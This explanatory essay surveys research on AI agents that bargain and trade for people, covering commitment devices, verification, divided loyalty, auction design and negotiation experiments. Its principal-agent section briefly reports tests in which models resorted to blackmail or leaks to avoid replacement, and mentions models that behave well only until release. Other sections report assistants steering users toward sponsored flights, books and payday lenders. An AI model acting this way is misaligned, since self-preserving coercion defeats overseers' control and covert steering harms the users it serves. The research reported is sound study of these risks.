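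| What the commissions do | True payoffs with armies | True payoffs without armies | Payoffs in the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now face the same choices as before under different names. If they play the same way, each country gets what it would have got by default, except that a clash gives each country a payoff of 1 instead of starting a war.

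For this to be safe, both countries' instructions must be public and binding, and each set must take effect only if the other country gives matching instructions. Otherwise one country could secretly tell its commission to arm. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that each principal submit a program that reads the other's program, plays the agreed game if the two match, and sends the army if they don't. They prove that every safe Pareto improvement is an equilibrium of this kind, as long as the default gives each principal at least what the others can't stop her from getting.

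The commissions must also act on the altered payoffs. If they pursued their countries' true interests instead, both would demand, because a clash without armies does no harm and demanding would be the best choice whatever the other side did. Each country would then get 1. A country whose rival would have yielded by default would get 1 instead of 2, so the change would no longer be safe for it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that removing such an option doesn't affect their play. They also assume that representatives play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. People sometimes violate this second assumption by settling on an outcome because its name stands out. Language models may do so too, since their choices can depend on wording, and principals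 would have to test for this before relying on the guarantee.

Sometimes only one principal needs to change her instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. One has an incentive to steal it, so the other guards it closely, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner verifiably forbids theft and adjusts how it values its remaining options, the other robot does best to guard the resource less closely. In one outcome, the owners' payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5.

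### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that verifying whether a representative follows altered payoffs takes a great deal of insight into how it makes decisions. They prefer promises that others can check by watching what the parties do. In one version, the two sides agree on what they will do after each combination of moves in a token game, then play it by announcing moves that mean nothing in themselves. A court or their reputations can enforce the agreement. The payoffs in the token game are the real ones, so nobody has to give an agent false values.

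*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds side payments. In its variant of the game of Chicken, each player loses 9 if both dare. The second player also has an option that gives the first player 8 and himself nothing, which he would never choose unpaid. If the players agree to use this option and compensate him for it, they can move every payoff halfway to 5. Each player then loses only 2 if both dare, and the agreement makes no outcome worse for either player.

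The split-the-difference example is harder to improve. To preserve the agents' incentives, a token game may only rescale each principal's payoffs and shift them by a constant. When the price is 8 or 2, the principals already share the full gain of 10, so neither can get more unless the other gets less. The gains of 8 and 2 must therefore stay the same, which fixes both the scale and the constant, so the payoffs from a clash also stay at 0.

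For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside investor. Suppose he expects the agents to clash one time in five. The principals promise to trade even after a clash and then give him the whole gain of 10. The promise is worth 2 to him on average. If he pays each principal 1 in advance, both are better off by 1 in every case, and they still lose as much from a clash as before. But he profits from clashes, so the scheme is safe only if he can't influence the agents.

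### What AI agents can show each other

In theory, a principal can show the buyer her AI agent's code and prompt, whereas a parliament can't show anyone a commissioner's mind. But she can also show him one prompt and run another, replace the prompt after he checks it, or describe it misleadingly. Secure hardware can prove which program is running, but it can't stop her from contacting the buyer herself when the talks fail. If he expects her to do that, he has little reason to give in to an agent that holds out for 6.

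Principals may also want to prove that their agents are restrained. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), a theoretical working paper, models a seller whose agent sets personalised prices and a buyer whose agent decides whether to accept them. Each principal first fixes a mandate that is hard to override. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of her agent's estimate of the object's value, m_S, and the buyer demands a share σ of his agent's estimate, m_B. They can trade only when (1 − η)m_S ≤ (1 − σ)m_B.

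Suppose both shares are 20 per cent. The seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay no more than 72. There is no trade, although both principals chose the same rule and both agents followed it. Proof that the seller's agent kept to its rule wouldn't lead to a trade, because the agents disagree about the value.

Xie therefore distinguishes evidence about the seller's information from evidence about her agent's conduct. Evidence that the agent had good grounds for a high estimate can justify a high price, while evidence that it applied the promised rule can rule out unauthorised overcharging. A claim about a price may depend on what the principal authorised, which data the agent used and whether the stated code produced the offer. Xie's benchmark multiplies the coverage of these three parts, so evidence that covers 90 per cent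 of each covers about 73 per cent of the whole claim. None of this evidence proves what the object is worth, or that an agent serves intentions its principal never expressed.

In the model, principals who can't verify each other's agents give their own agents rigid rules. Sellers release less information, and buyers demand a larger surplus. Better verification lets both sides give their agents more discretion. But a seller may provide too little verification, because she bears the cost while the buyer saves on inspection, or too much, when it helps her charge more. Technology that proves an agent's restraint could also prove to a buyer that the seller's agent will never accept less than 6.

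### Choosing an agent to suit the opponent

Most principals will probably choose among existing models and settings instead of writing an agent's preferences themselves. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game played before the agents meet. In an invented example, two principals each choose between a strong and a cheap model, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens his bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both choose cheap models and the second adds the tool, giving each a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, their payoffs would be 3.91 and 4.23.

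Madmon and Tennenholtz then use published results from bargaining games between 13 language models, averaged over many market settings. If each principal picks the model that does best against the other's choice, the only equilibrium pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A platform could raise the principals' combined payoff by about 11 per cent by allowing only Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash. Allowing that model too would create an equilibrium worse than the original one. Recommending pairs of models and rewarding principals who follow the advice would raise the payoff by about 30 per cent, or about 20 per cent after deducting the rewards.

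The models in this exercise are old, so its figures are weak evidence about markets with current ones. A principal might also choose a model because it is tough and refuses poor offers that she would accept, or because it is skilled at finding better deals, and average payoffs can't distinguish these two reasons.

### Obedience or service

An agent that pursued the seller's true preferences would accept 5.50 even if she had told it her cost was 6, and a buyer who knew this would ignore her figure. When the buyer can see her instructions and they bind the agent, she benefits from faithfulness to those instructions, even when one has become costly to follow.

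If the buyer can't see the instructions and doesn't expect tough ones, the seller wants an agent that serves her true interests and would accept 5.50. The agents in the token games are also of this kind, because they bargain over their principals' real payoffs.

When both sides use obedient agents, both can lose. Agents given figures of 6 and 4 will lose the whole gain of 10 while following their instructions. An agent that cared about its principal's true interests could warn her and ask for a new figure, but if the other side knows the agent will do this, it has a reason to hold out. A principal can avoid choosing between these two kinds of agent only by agreeing on exceptions with the other side in advance, as in a safe Pareto improvement.

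Economic models of AI markets often treat an agent's behaviour as evidence of its principal's preferences. This inference fails under strategic delegation, even if the agent is perfectly obedient and competent. If a seller's agent refuses every price below 6, an observer learns what the seller told the agent, but the seller's cost may still be 0.

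## Agents that also serve someone else

An agent's loyalty is divided when the company that supplies it, the platform where it trades, or another of its clients would earn more from a different deal. Its refusal to sell below 6 may then reflect that party's interests rather than its principal's cost or instructions.

### Agents that users bring and agents that platforms lend

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents by who provides them. A shopper can bring her own agent, such as one built on an Anthropic model, and use it at both Walmart and Amazon, neither of which controls its programming. Or she can borrow the platform's agent, such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Shahidi and colleagues call this a "bowling-shoe" agent because bowling alleys lend customers shoes. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, points out that such assistants put advice inside the search page, whereas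 shoppers used to weigh separate sources for themselves.

An agent borrowed from the platform needs no set-up, responds quickly and can use data and tools that outsiders can't. But the platform can also use it to steer customers towards whatever earns the platform the most, or to leave out goods on other platforms. A customer's own agent can compare platforms and keep her data private, though she may have to pay for it and the platform may restrict its access. Lending an agent has drawbacks for the platform too, because the computing is expensive and customers who suspect its motives may stay away.

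A shopper can reasonably choose an agent that steers her. If the platform's data save her 12 on a typical purchase and steering costs her 5, she is 7 better off than with a perfectly loyal agent that lacks the data. But she can't see either number. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* quotes Shahidi as saying that the technology could support either kind of agent. He expects the outcome to depend on what firms build and which kinds of access regulators protect.

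A user who brings her own agent can't be sure it is loyal, since hardly anybody builds their own model. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues think suppliers may end up giving agents away and earning money from advertising. A supplier's agent may also favour the supplier's other products. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write software. Each received 25 programming tasks that required a call to some company's AI services. When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's programming kit more than 80 per cent of the time, and Codex nearly always used OpenAI's.

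The researchers then ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, without the Claude Code program, and it chose Anthropic's kit only 22 per cent of the time. When the prompt described OpenAI's kit as better, the model chose Anthropic's 88 per cent of the time inside Claude Code and 16 per cent outside it. Free Systems attributes the gap to a note in Claude Code about when to use its instructions for Anthropic's kit, although the note doesn't tell the model to prefer that kit. The researchers had invented the evidence in favour of OpenAI, and the model's reasoning included a remark that this evidence looked designed to push a choice, so ignoring it wasn't necessarily disloyal. Even so, users of the same model got different choices because of text the supplier had added.

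### How well an assistant can steer

The strongest evidence that steering works on people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue, which they would then receive. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to an assistant that ran on Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

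| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with orders to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so placement alone had little effect, while persuasion nearly tripled the search page's rate. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another.

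The experiments measure influence better than harm. Because sponsorship was assigned at random, sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the assistant had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as the rest. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. In real markets, sellers who pay for promotion may have worse or more expensive products, which would make buyers' losses larger.

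Salvi and colleagues ordered their assistants to persuade, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the company deploying them only suggests that they favour its sponsors. Each of 23 models played a travel assistant helping a user choose between a sponsored flight and another at little more than half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to users who seemed poor.

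Whether these models were disloyal depends on whose agents they were. They served the company that deployed them, but a user who asks for a recommendation will probably assume the assistant works for her. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes separating the two roles, with a neutral adviser for the buyer and an openly commercial agent for the merchant.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten open models and two OpenAI models from the original study. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, but only 1.0 per cent of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The same request reduced the OpenAI models' rate from 53 per cent to zero. Such measurements are easily distorted. Maier and colleagues initially got a rate of 4.7 per cent because the model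 classifying the replies reached its word limit before giving a verdict.

The table works because it shows the price difference that the recommendation didn't reflect. But the user has to do part of the work she delegated, which she can't do if the agent buys without consulting her. A worse problem is that the two OpenAI models, when prompted to promote payday lenders, did so in all 200 conversations with users in financial trouble. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison to solve this.

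An assistant can also steer a buyer by choosing which questions to ask, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows with synthetic shoppers. Suppose a sponsor's laptop has the best battery. The assistant asks the buyer about battery life but never about weight, and she truthfully says she wants long battery life. A recommender unaware of the sponsorship then picks the sponsor's laptop, even though she cares more about weight. An auditor who checked only whether the recommendation fit her answers would find nothing wrong.

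Conversely, a model may favour a brand that has paid nobody. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) finds stable preferences for particular brands and countries, which probably come partly from the training data. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) finds that models favour options connected with themselves, and that this preference depends on which model they identify as. Claude Code might therefore favour Anthropic without anyone intending it. Wu and colleagues rule out such explanations by choosing the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial. But *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most studies send researchers' own queries directly to models rather than testing the products consumers use. Free Systems' results suggest that these products can behave very differently from models queried directly.

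### A broker with two clients in one auction

An agent may also have a second goal that it pursues only when this leaves its principal no worse off. In *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023) imagine a broker who bids for two clients in the same auction. He gets each client the best result he can, but when two bids are equally good for one client, he chooses the one that is better for the other. An AI supplier whose model bids for many people at once could be in the same position.

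Suppose a broker bids for two clients in a second-price auction for a painting, and nobody else takes part. Client A values the painting at 100 and client B values it at 80. If the broker bids truthfully for both, A wins and pays 80. If he bids 0 for B instead, A wins and pays the seller nothing. B loses either way, so the broker has kept his duty to both clients. A broker with a grudge against A could bid 99 for B and make A pay 99, and B would still lose and pay nothing.

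A mechanism is nonbossy if no participant i can change what others get or pay by changing her report unless her own outcome f_i or payment p_i also changes. The second-price auction doesn't meet this condition, because B's losing bid sets the price A pays, and B can change that bid while still losing and paying nothing.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, whatever hidden secondary goals participants have, if and only if the mechanism is nonbossy and dominant-strategy incentive compatible in the ordinary sense. In such a mechanism, a lie that changes others' results must also change the liar's own result, and can't improve it. In a bossy mechanism, some participant can change another's result without changing their own, and some secondary goal would give them a reason to do so.

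This robustness rules out most auctions. For a single object, if no participant can end up worse off by taking part and the mechanism uses no randomness, only sequential posted prices qualify. The seller approaches the buyers in a fixed order and offers each a fixed price until one accepts. B's answer affects A only by determining whether B gets the painting. But if the seller offers it to B first for 70, B buys it even though A values it more. No mechanism of this kind always sells to the buyer with the highest value, and none achieves the highest possible revenue.

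The loss can be modest. With two buyers whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a second-price auction gives the object to someone who values it at 2/3 on average. If the seller instead offers it to the first buyer for 1/2 and gives it to the second if the first refuses, the average is 5/8, about 6 per cent less. The prices that maximize revenue are 5/8 for the first buyer and then 1/2 for the second. They earn 25/64 on average, also about 6 per cent less than the 5/12 from the best auction. But the seller has to know the distribution of values to set these prices. The loss is much larger in collective decisions. A mechanism that can choose among three or more sites for a hospital, for example, can be robust in this sense only if it lets one participant dictate the choice.

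Randomness offers a less disruptive solution. Paes Leme and colleagues suggest running the original mechanism nearly always, and occasionally running one in which any increase in a bid raises the chance of winning. This resembles the randomised auction that lets agents keep learning when they lose. Suppose that in 1 per cent of cases the seller picks A or B at random and offers that client the painting at a random price between 0 and 200. Bidding 0 for B now costs B an average of 0.08, so a broker who never sacrifices one client for another will bid truthfully. But the same bid saves A about 79, so a broker who gave A's interests even a hundredth of the weight of B's would still bid 0. The theory therefore offers little protection against agents like Wu and colleagues' travel assistants, which often recommended a flight that cost the user far more.

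### Restricting what a biased delegate may offer

A principal whose agent is willing to sacrifice her interests can limit the deals it may offer. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) work out what a principal can achieve this way when she can reach a third party, such as a parts supplier, only through a delegate. The delegate and the third party each have private information. The principal decides in advance which menus of contracts the delegate may offer, such as lists of quantities and prices. The delegate picks a permitted menu, and the third party picks a contract from it or walks away.

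The principal can achieve a rule for turning the delegate's and the third party's private information into outcomes if and only if the rule meets two conditions for each of them. The delegate must do best on average by acting on his true information, and he must not expect to lose by taking part. Telling the truth must be a dominant strategy for the third party, and she must be willing to take part even after she learns the delegate's information.

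Her condition is stricter because she sees the menu before she decides. Suppose a rule pays a supplier 40 for a part when the principal's need is slight and 80 when it is urgent, with both equally likely. A supplier with a cost of 50 would agree to this in advance, since she expects to receive 60. But when a delegate offers her 40, she can infer that the need is slight, and she refuses. A principal who wants to buy from her in both cases has to pay at least 50 in each.

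When a rule meets both conditions, the principal can implement it by permitting one menu for each type of delegate. Each menu lists the contract the rule assigns to each type of third party. The third party then has no reason to pick a contract meant for another type, and the delegate has no reason to pick another type's menu.

Thereze and Vaidya apply the theorem to three problems:

- **Procurement.** A division buys for an organisation but cares too little about the cost. The organisation should give it full flexibility up to a cap on expected spending. Under further assumptions, it can simply set a maximum price for each quantity.
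- **Partnerships.** Two people own an asset together, and one of them has to propose the terms on which either buys the other out. A central mechanism can always give the asset to whoever values it more if their shares are similar enough. Delegation can't, whatever their shares.
- **Resale.** A seller who reaches a consumer through an intermediary can earn as much as in the best auction between the two of them. She ties the resale price to her wholesale price and agrees to buy back unsold goods, since intermediaries with little use for the product would otherwise not stock it.

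To choose the best menus, the principal must know how her delegate's interests differ from hers. If an AI agent's bias is unknown, she can count only on the worst result that her restrictions allow. Thereze and Vaidya note that the third party's stricter condition would disappear if the delegate could run a mechanism that hid his information until the third party had reported hers. Software might be able to do this, perhaps on secure hardware of the kind that Stephenson and colleagues propose for selling inventions.

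### Motivating the software or binding its supplier

Thereze and Vaidya's delegate compares menus by what he gains from them. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the tools economists use to study such delegates also apply to language models. They consider systems in which a person or a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, which hold information that the supervisor lacks. Checking all of that information would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba and colleagues also cite experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had given them.

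Economists call the resulting problems moral hazard and adverse selection. In moral hazard, an agent takes hidden actions after it gets the job, as when a model secretly works against its user. The usual remedy is incentives. In adverse selection, an agent conceals beforehand what kind of agent it is, as when a model behaves well only until its developer releases it. The usual remedy is screening, which means offering terms that lead agents to reveal their type.

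In Rauba and colleagues' illustration, an employer can't see whether a miner works hard. A bonus of 100 for finding gold gives the miner enough reason to make the effort and raises the employer's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. But a language model gains nothing from the bonus. Shahidi and colleagues observe that software gets no utility from pay, though they use the point to explain why agents may be cheap. Screening has the same problem. Careful drivers reveal their type to an insurer by accepting a policy that pays less after an accident in exchange for a lower premium. A model that is indifferent to the terms has no reason to choose the ones that reveal its type.

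Rauba and colleagues answer the related objection that models may not be rational by pointing out that developers train them to optimise objective functions. But a model trained with rewards does not necessarily seek rewards afterwards. A fixed preference between the two companies' programming kits can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 chose differently inside and outside Claude Code. Rauba and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with a language model would be, and suggest treating the model's public release as the moment of agreement.

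Rauba and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic which suggest that incentives other than money can also affect a model's behaviour. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The threat of replacement might discipline an employee, but it made these models behave worse.

Principal–agent theory is more convincing when it describes what supervisors can't see than when it prescribes rewards for software. One remedy that Rauba and colleagues list, restricting the feasible outcomes, doesn't depend on assumptions about what the agent wants. For example, separate software can enforce a spending cap whatever the agent's goals are.

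Companies, unlike their software, respond to money. If a supplier earns 10 from each sale that its agent steers and one such sale in ten is detected, a penalty above 100 per detected sale makes steering unprofitable. Concealment weakens this deterrent. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, telling the assistant to hide its intent roughly halved detection, yet 41 per cent of participants still chose a sponsored book. Enforcement would need auditors who can inspect prompts and payments, because most customers won't know they have anything to complain about.

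The Capitol Forum's opinion piece *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* calls for a fiduciary standard, which would legally require AI agents to serve their users' interests. It responds to the objection that loyalty is too hard to ensure in such complex systems by arguing that companies that can't ensure it shouldn't deploy them. A ban on hidden commissions would be easier to apply than a general duty of loyalty, because a supplier knows who pays it but may not know which brands its model favours. A general duty would, however, give the supplier a reason to find out which brands those are.

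It isn't always obvious which company to bind. In Wu and colleagues' scenario, the travel company writes the sponsorship prompt, but the assistant follows it 28 or 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The travel company could test several models before choosing one, while the model's developer may never learn of the prompt. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers may have no supplier to hold responsible, so it has to rely on its own tests and limits.

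## What experiments show about how AI agents serve their principals

Testers can't score an agent without knowing what its principal wants. Some experimenters let people say what they want and trade real goods. The agents can then misunderstand people, as they might in a real market, but nobody knows exactly how much each person would have paid. Other experimenters write a payoff formula into the agent's prompt. They can measure every loss precisely, but only because they assume the agent knows its principal's preferences.

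### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of 100 dollars, volunteered to let AI agents trade for them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

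Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods.

The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the model made no difference.

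| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was about 20 dollars, so the weaker model cost its principal 12 or 13 per cent of the price, whether it was buying or selling. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did. The price estimates compare the same items across markets, so they don't simply reflect Opus agents having better things to sell. But the agents chose their own trading partners, and Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

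The two extra deals are a large advantage, since the average participant made fewer than six in each market. They may have come partly at the expense of people with Haiku, because an agent that reaches an item first takes it from the others. Giving everybody a better model does not obviously increase trade, since the real market, where everybody had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199.

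Participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Their ratings of the deals' fairness hardly differed. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The sample is too small to establish this, since even a split of 19 to 9 would not have been statistically significant. People may also care more about which things they get than about paying two dollars extra. Still, these participants could compare four outcomes, while a principal in an ordinary market sees only one.

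Some participants asked for a hard bargainer and others for a pleasant one, but the choice made no significant difference. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent didn't pay less. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy and his agent stayed in character throughout, which suggests the agents weren't just ignoring their instructions. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents does affect the agents' performance.

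The most obvious failure came from missing information. An agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had guessed his taste perfectly, but how much somebody wants a snowboard depends on whether he has one, and a ten-minute interview about hundreds of possible purchases will miss many such facts. The agent could have avoided the mistake by asking him before it closed the deal, but the experiment's design did not allow this. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way.

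### Bargaining against a theoretical benchmark

When researchers assign the payoffs, they can compare agents with ideal play. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, use a problem from supply-chain economics. A supplier makes a product for 30 a unit and a retailer sells it for 60. The retailer has to order before it knows the demand, which averages 80 units in a good market and 40 in a poor one, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Only the retailer's agent knows which market it is in. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and they get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds.

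If demand follows a normal distribution, the best order in the good market is 80 units. The retailer would sell about 76 of them on average and take in about 4,560, while the supplier would spend 2,400. Any payment between those two amounts splits a gain of about 2,160. The agents also have discount factors, so a deal loses value if it is delayed. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same deal now. The prompts include all of these figures and formulas, but no instructions on how to bargain.

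Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes optimal offers given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly after seeing the other's offers. In this equilibrium the two sides need 1.25 rounds on average. In the main comparison, where each model bargained with itself, the agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and obtained 95.4 per cent of the possible gain, but took about three rounds. The most capable model from each company obtained 98.9 per cent of the possible gain on average, and the weakest ones 91.0 per cent.

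Once Liang and Xu apply the discount factors, the agents keep only 66 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 96 per cent in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this result as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses. A round between two AI systems takes seconds, so a firm would rarely lose anything by waiting for a third round.

How the agents divided the gain is more relevant to faithfulness. When the supplier was much more patient than the retailer, the equilibrium gave the supplier about 87 per cent, but suppliers' agents got only 60 per cent. When the retailer was the more patient side, its agent got 71 per cent instead of 91. The agent in the stronger position consistently gave up much of its advantage. It may have bargained badly, or its training may have taught it to prefer even splits. In the second case, it put some weight on the other side's interests when its instructions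 gave it no reason to.

Distance from the equilibrium is also a poor measure of how well an agent serves its principal, because the opponent may not play the equilibrium. When the three companies' leading models bargained with each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro departed furthest from the equilibrium as a buyer, in its principal's favour. The table combines these results with those of each model bargaining against itself, and shows the buyer's share of the gain before discounting.

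| Seller's agent | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Liang and Xu regard Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest of the three because it won the largest average share of the gain against other companies' models. But its average as a buyer was helped by facing Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, by far the weakest seller. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max got the largest share against every seller. The same model can therefore be the best choice for one side of a deal and the worst for the other. If a platform used Qwen3-Max for everybody, sellers would keep about 9 per cent of the gain, even though nobody had told the agents to favour buyers.

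Among models from the same company, the more capable one did better in both roles, as in Project Deal. GPT-5.2 kept 65 per cent when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini kept 48 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found large gaps among nine older models that negotiated over cars, electronics and homes. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal, by contrast, a weak model cost buyers about as much as it cost sellers.

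Zhu, Sun and colleagues also show why a single measure of skill can mislead. As a seller, GPT-4o mini earned the highest profit per completed sale, but it completed so few sales that its total profit was lower than the best models'. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale against the number of sales and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5, which sold often but at low prices.

### Telling an agent to be patient

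Liang and Xu also tested whether a principal gains by giving her own agent a false discount factor in its prompt. They tried factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for one side and kept the other side's at 0.9.

When the true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt gave the true value, but 0.9 was the highest value available, so no seller could exaggerate her patience. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for the seller if the prompt gave it as 0.9. Sellers seem to benefit from an agent that is as patient as possible, in line with the theory of strategic delegation.

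Results for buyers were less consistent. When the buyer's true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better for her if the prompt understated her patience. Understating it gained the buyer 278 with GPT-4o mini and 234 with GPT-5-mini, which are large amounts given that the buyer and seller together gain at most about 2,160 from a deal. Agents running on these two models evidently did not bargain well enough to profit from waiting.

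Two features of the design limit what a principal can learn from these results. Each agent's prompt contained both sides' discount factors, so a false figure misled the opponent as well as the principal's own agent. In a real market, the other side would not see the figure or have much reason to believe it. Liang and Xu also picked the best of three values after seeing the results of 15 negotiations per value in each condition, which exaggerates the gains from choosing well. Their tests do confirm that the figure in the prompt affects payoffs.

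They report that the discount factors account for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how agents divide the gain. But the four factors in that analysis explain only about 15 per cent of the total variation, so most of the difference between negotiations has other causes.

### Submitting a ranking

In a matching market, agents submit rankings instead of bargaining, and the rules determine who is matched with whom. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents in markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. They gave each agent a list of preferences and told it everyone else's, which made profitable lies as easy to find as possible. They ran each combination of rules, preferences, setting and model 100 times.

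One experiment compared five mechanisms against free negotiation, in which agents talked, applied and accepted or rejected each other over up to 30 rounds. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match at least 86 per cent of the time in every condition. Free negotiation produced one at most 60 per cent of the time when negotiators were paired at random in each round. Stable matches were more common when applicants chose whom to approach. In a few conditions nearly every match was then stable, but in most the rate was still well below that of deferred acceptance.

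The results depend on whether agents submit their true rankings. Hoshino and colleagues took their instructions for deferred acceptance, and for a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, from an experiment with people by Cerrone and colleagues. The variant gives some applicants better matches but makes the matching somewhat less stable. Applicants can occasionally gain by lying under the variant. The table also includes random serial dictatorship, in which applicants take turns in a random order and each gets her favourite among the remaining places.

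| Mechanism | Is honesty a dominant strategy? | Honest agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The figures for people under random serial dictatorship come from other experiments with different instructions, so that comparison is rougher. Even so, the agents seem much better than people at recognising when honesty is safe. The agents lied more under the variant, where lying can help, than under deferred acceptance, where it can't, while people did the reverse.

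An agent can sometimes serve its principal better by ranking schools dishonestly. The Boston mechanism fills places permanently in each round, so an applicant who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find her second choice already full. Agents often lied under this mechanism, and lying often got them a better match than they would have had if everybody had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, agents that lied were frequently worse off. They tried to game rules they didn't fully understand, and a simpler agent would have served their principals better.

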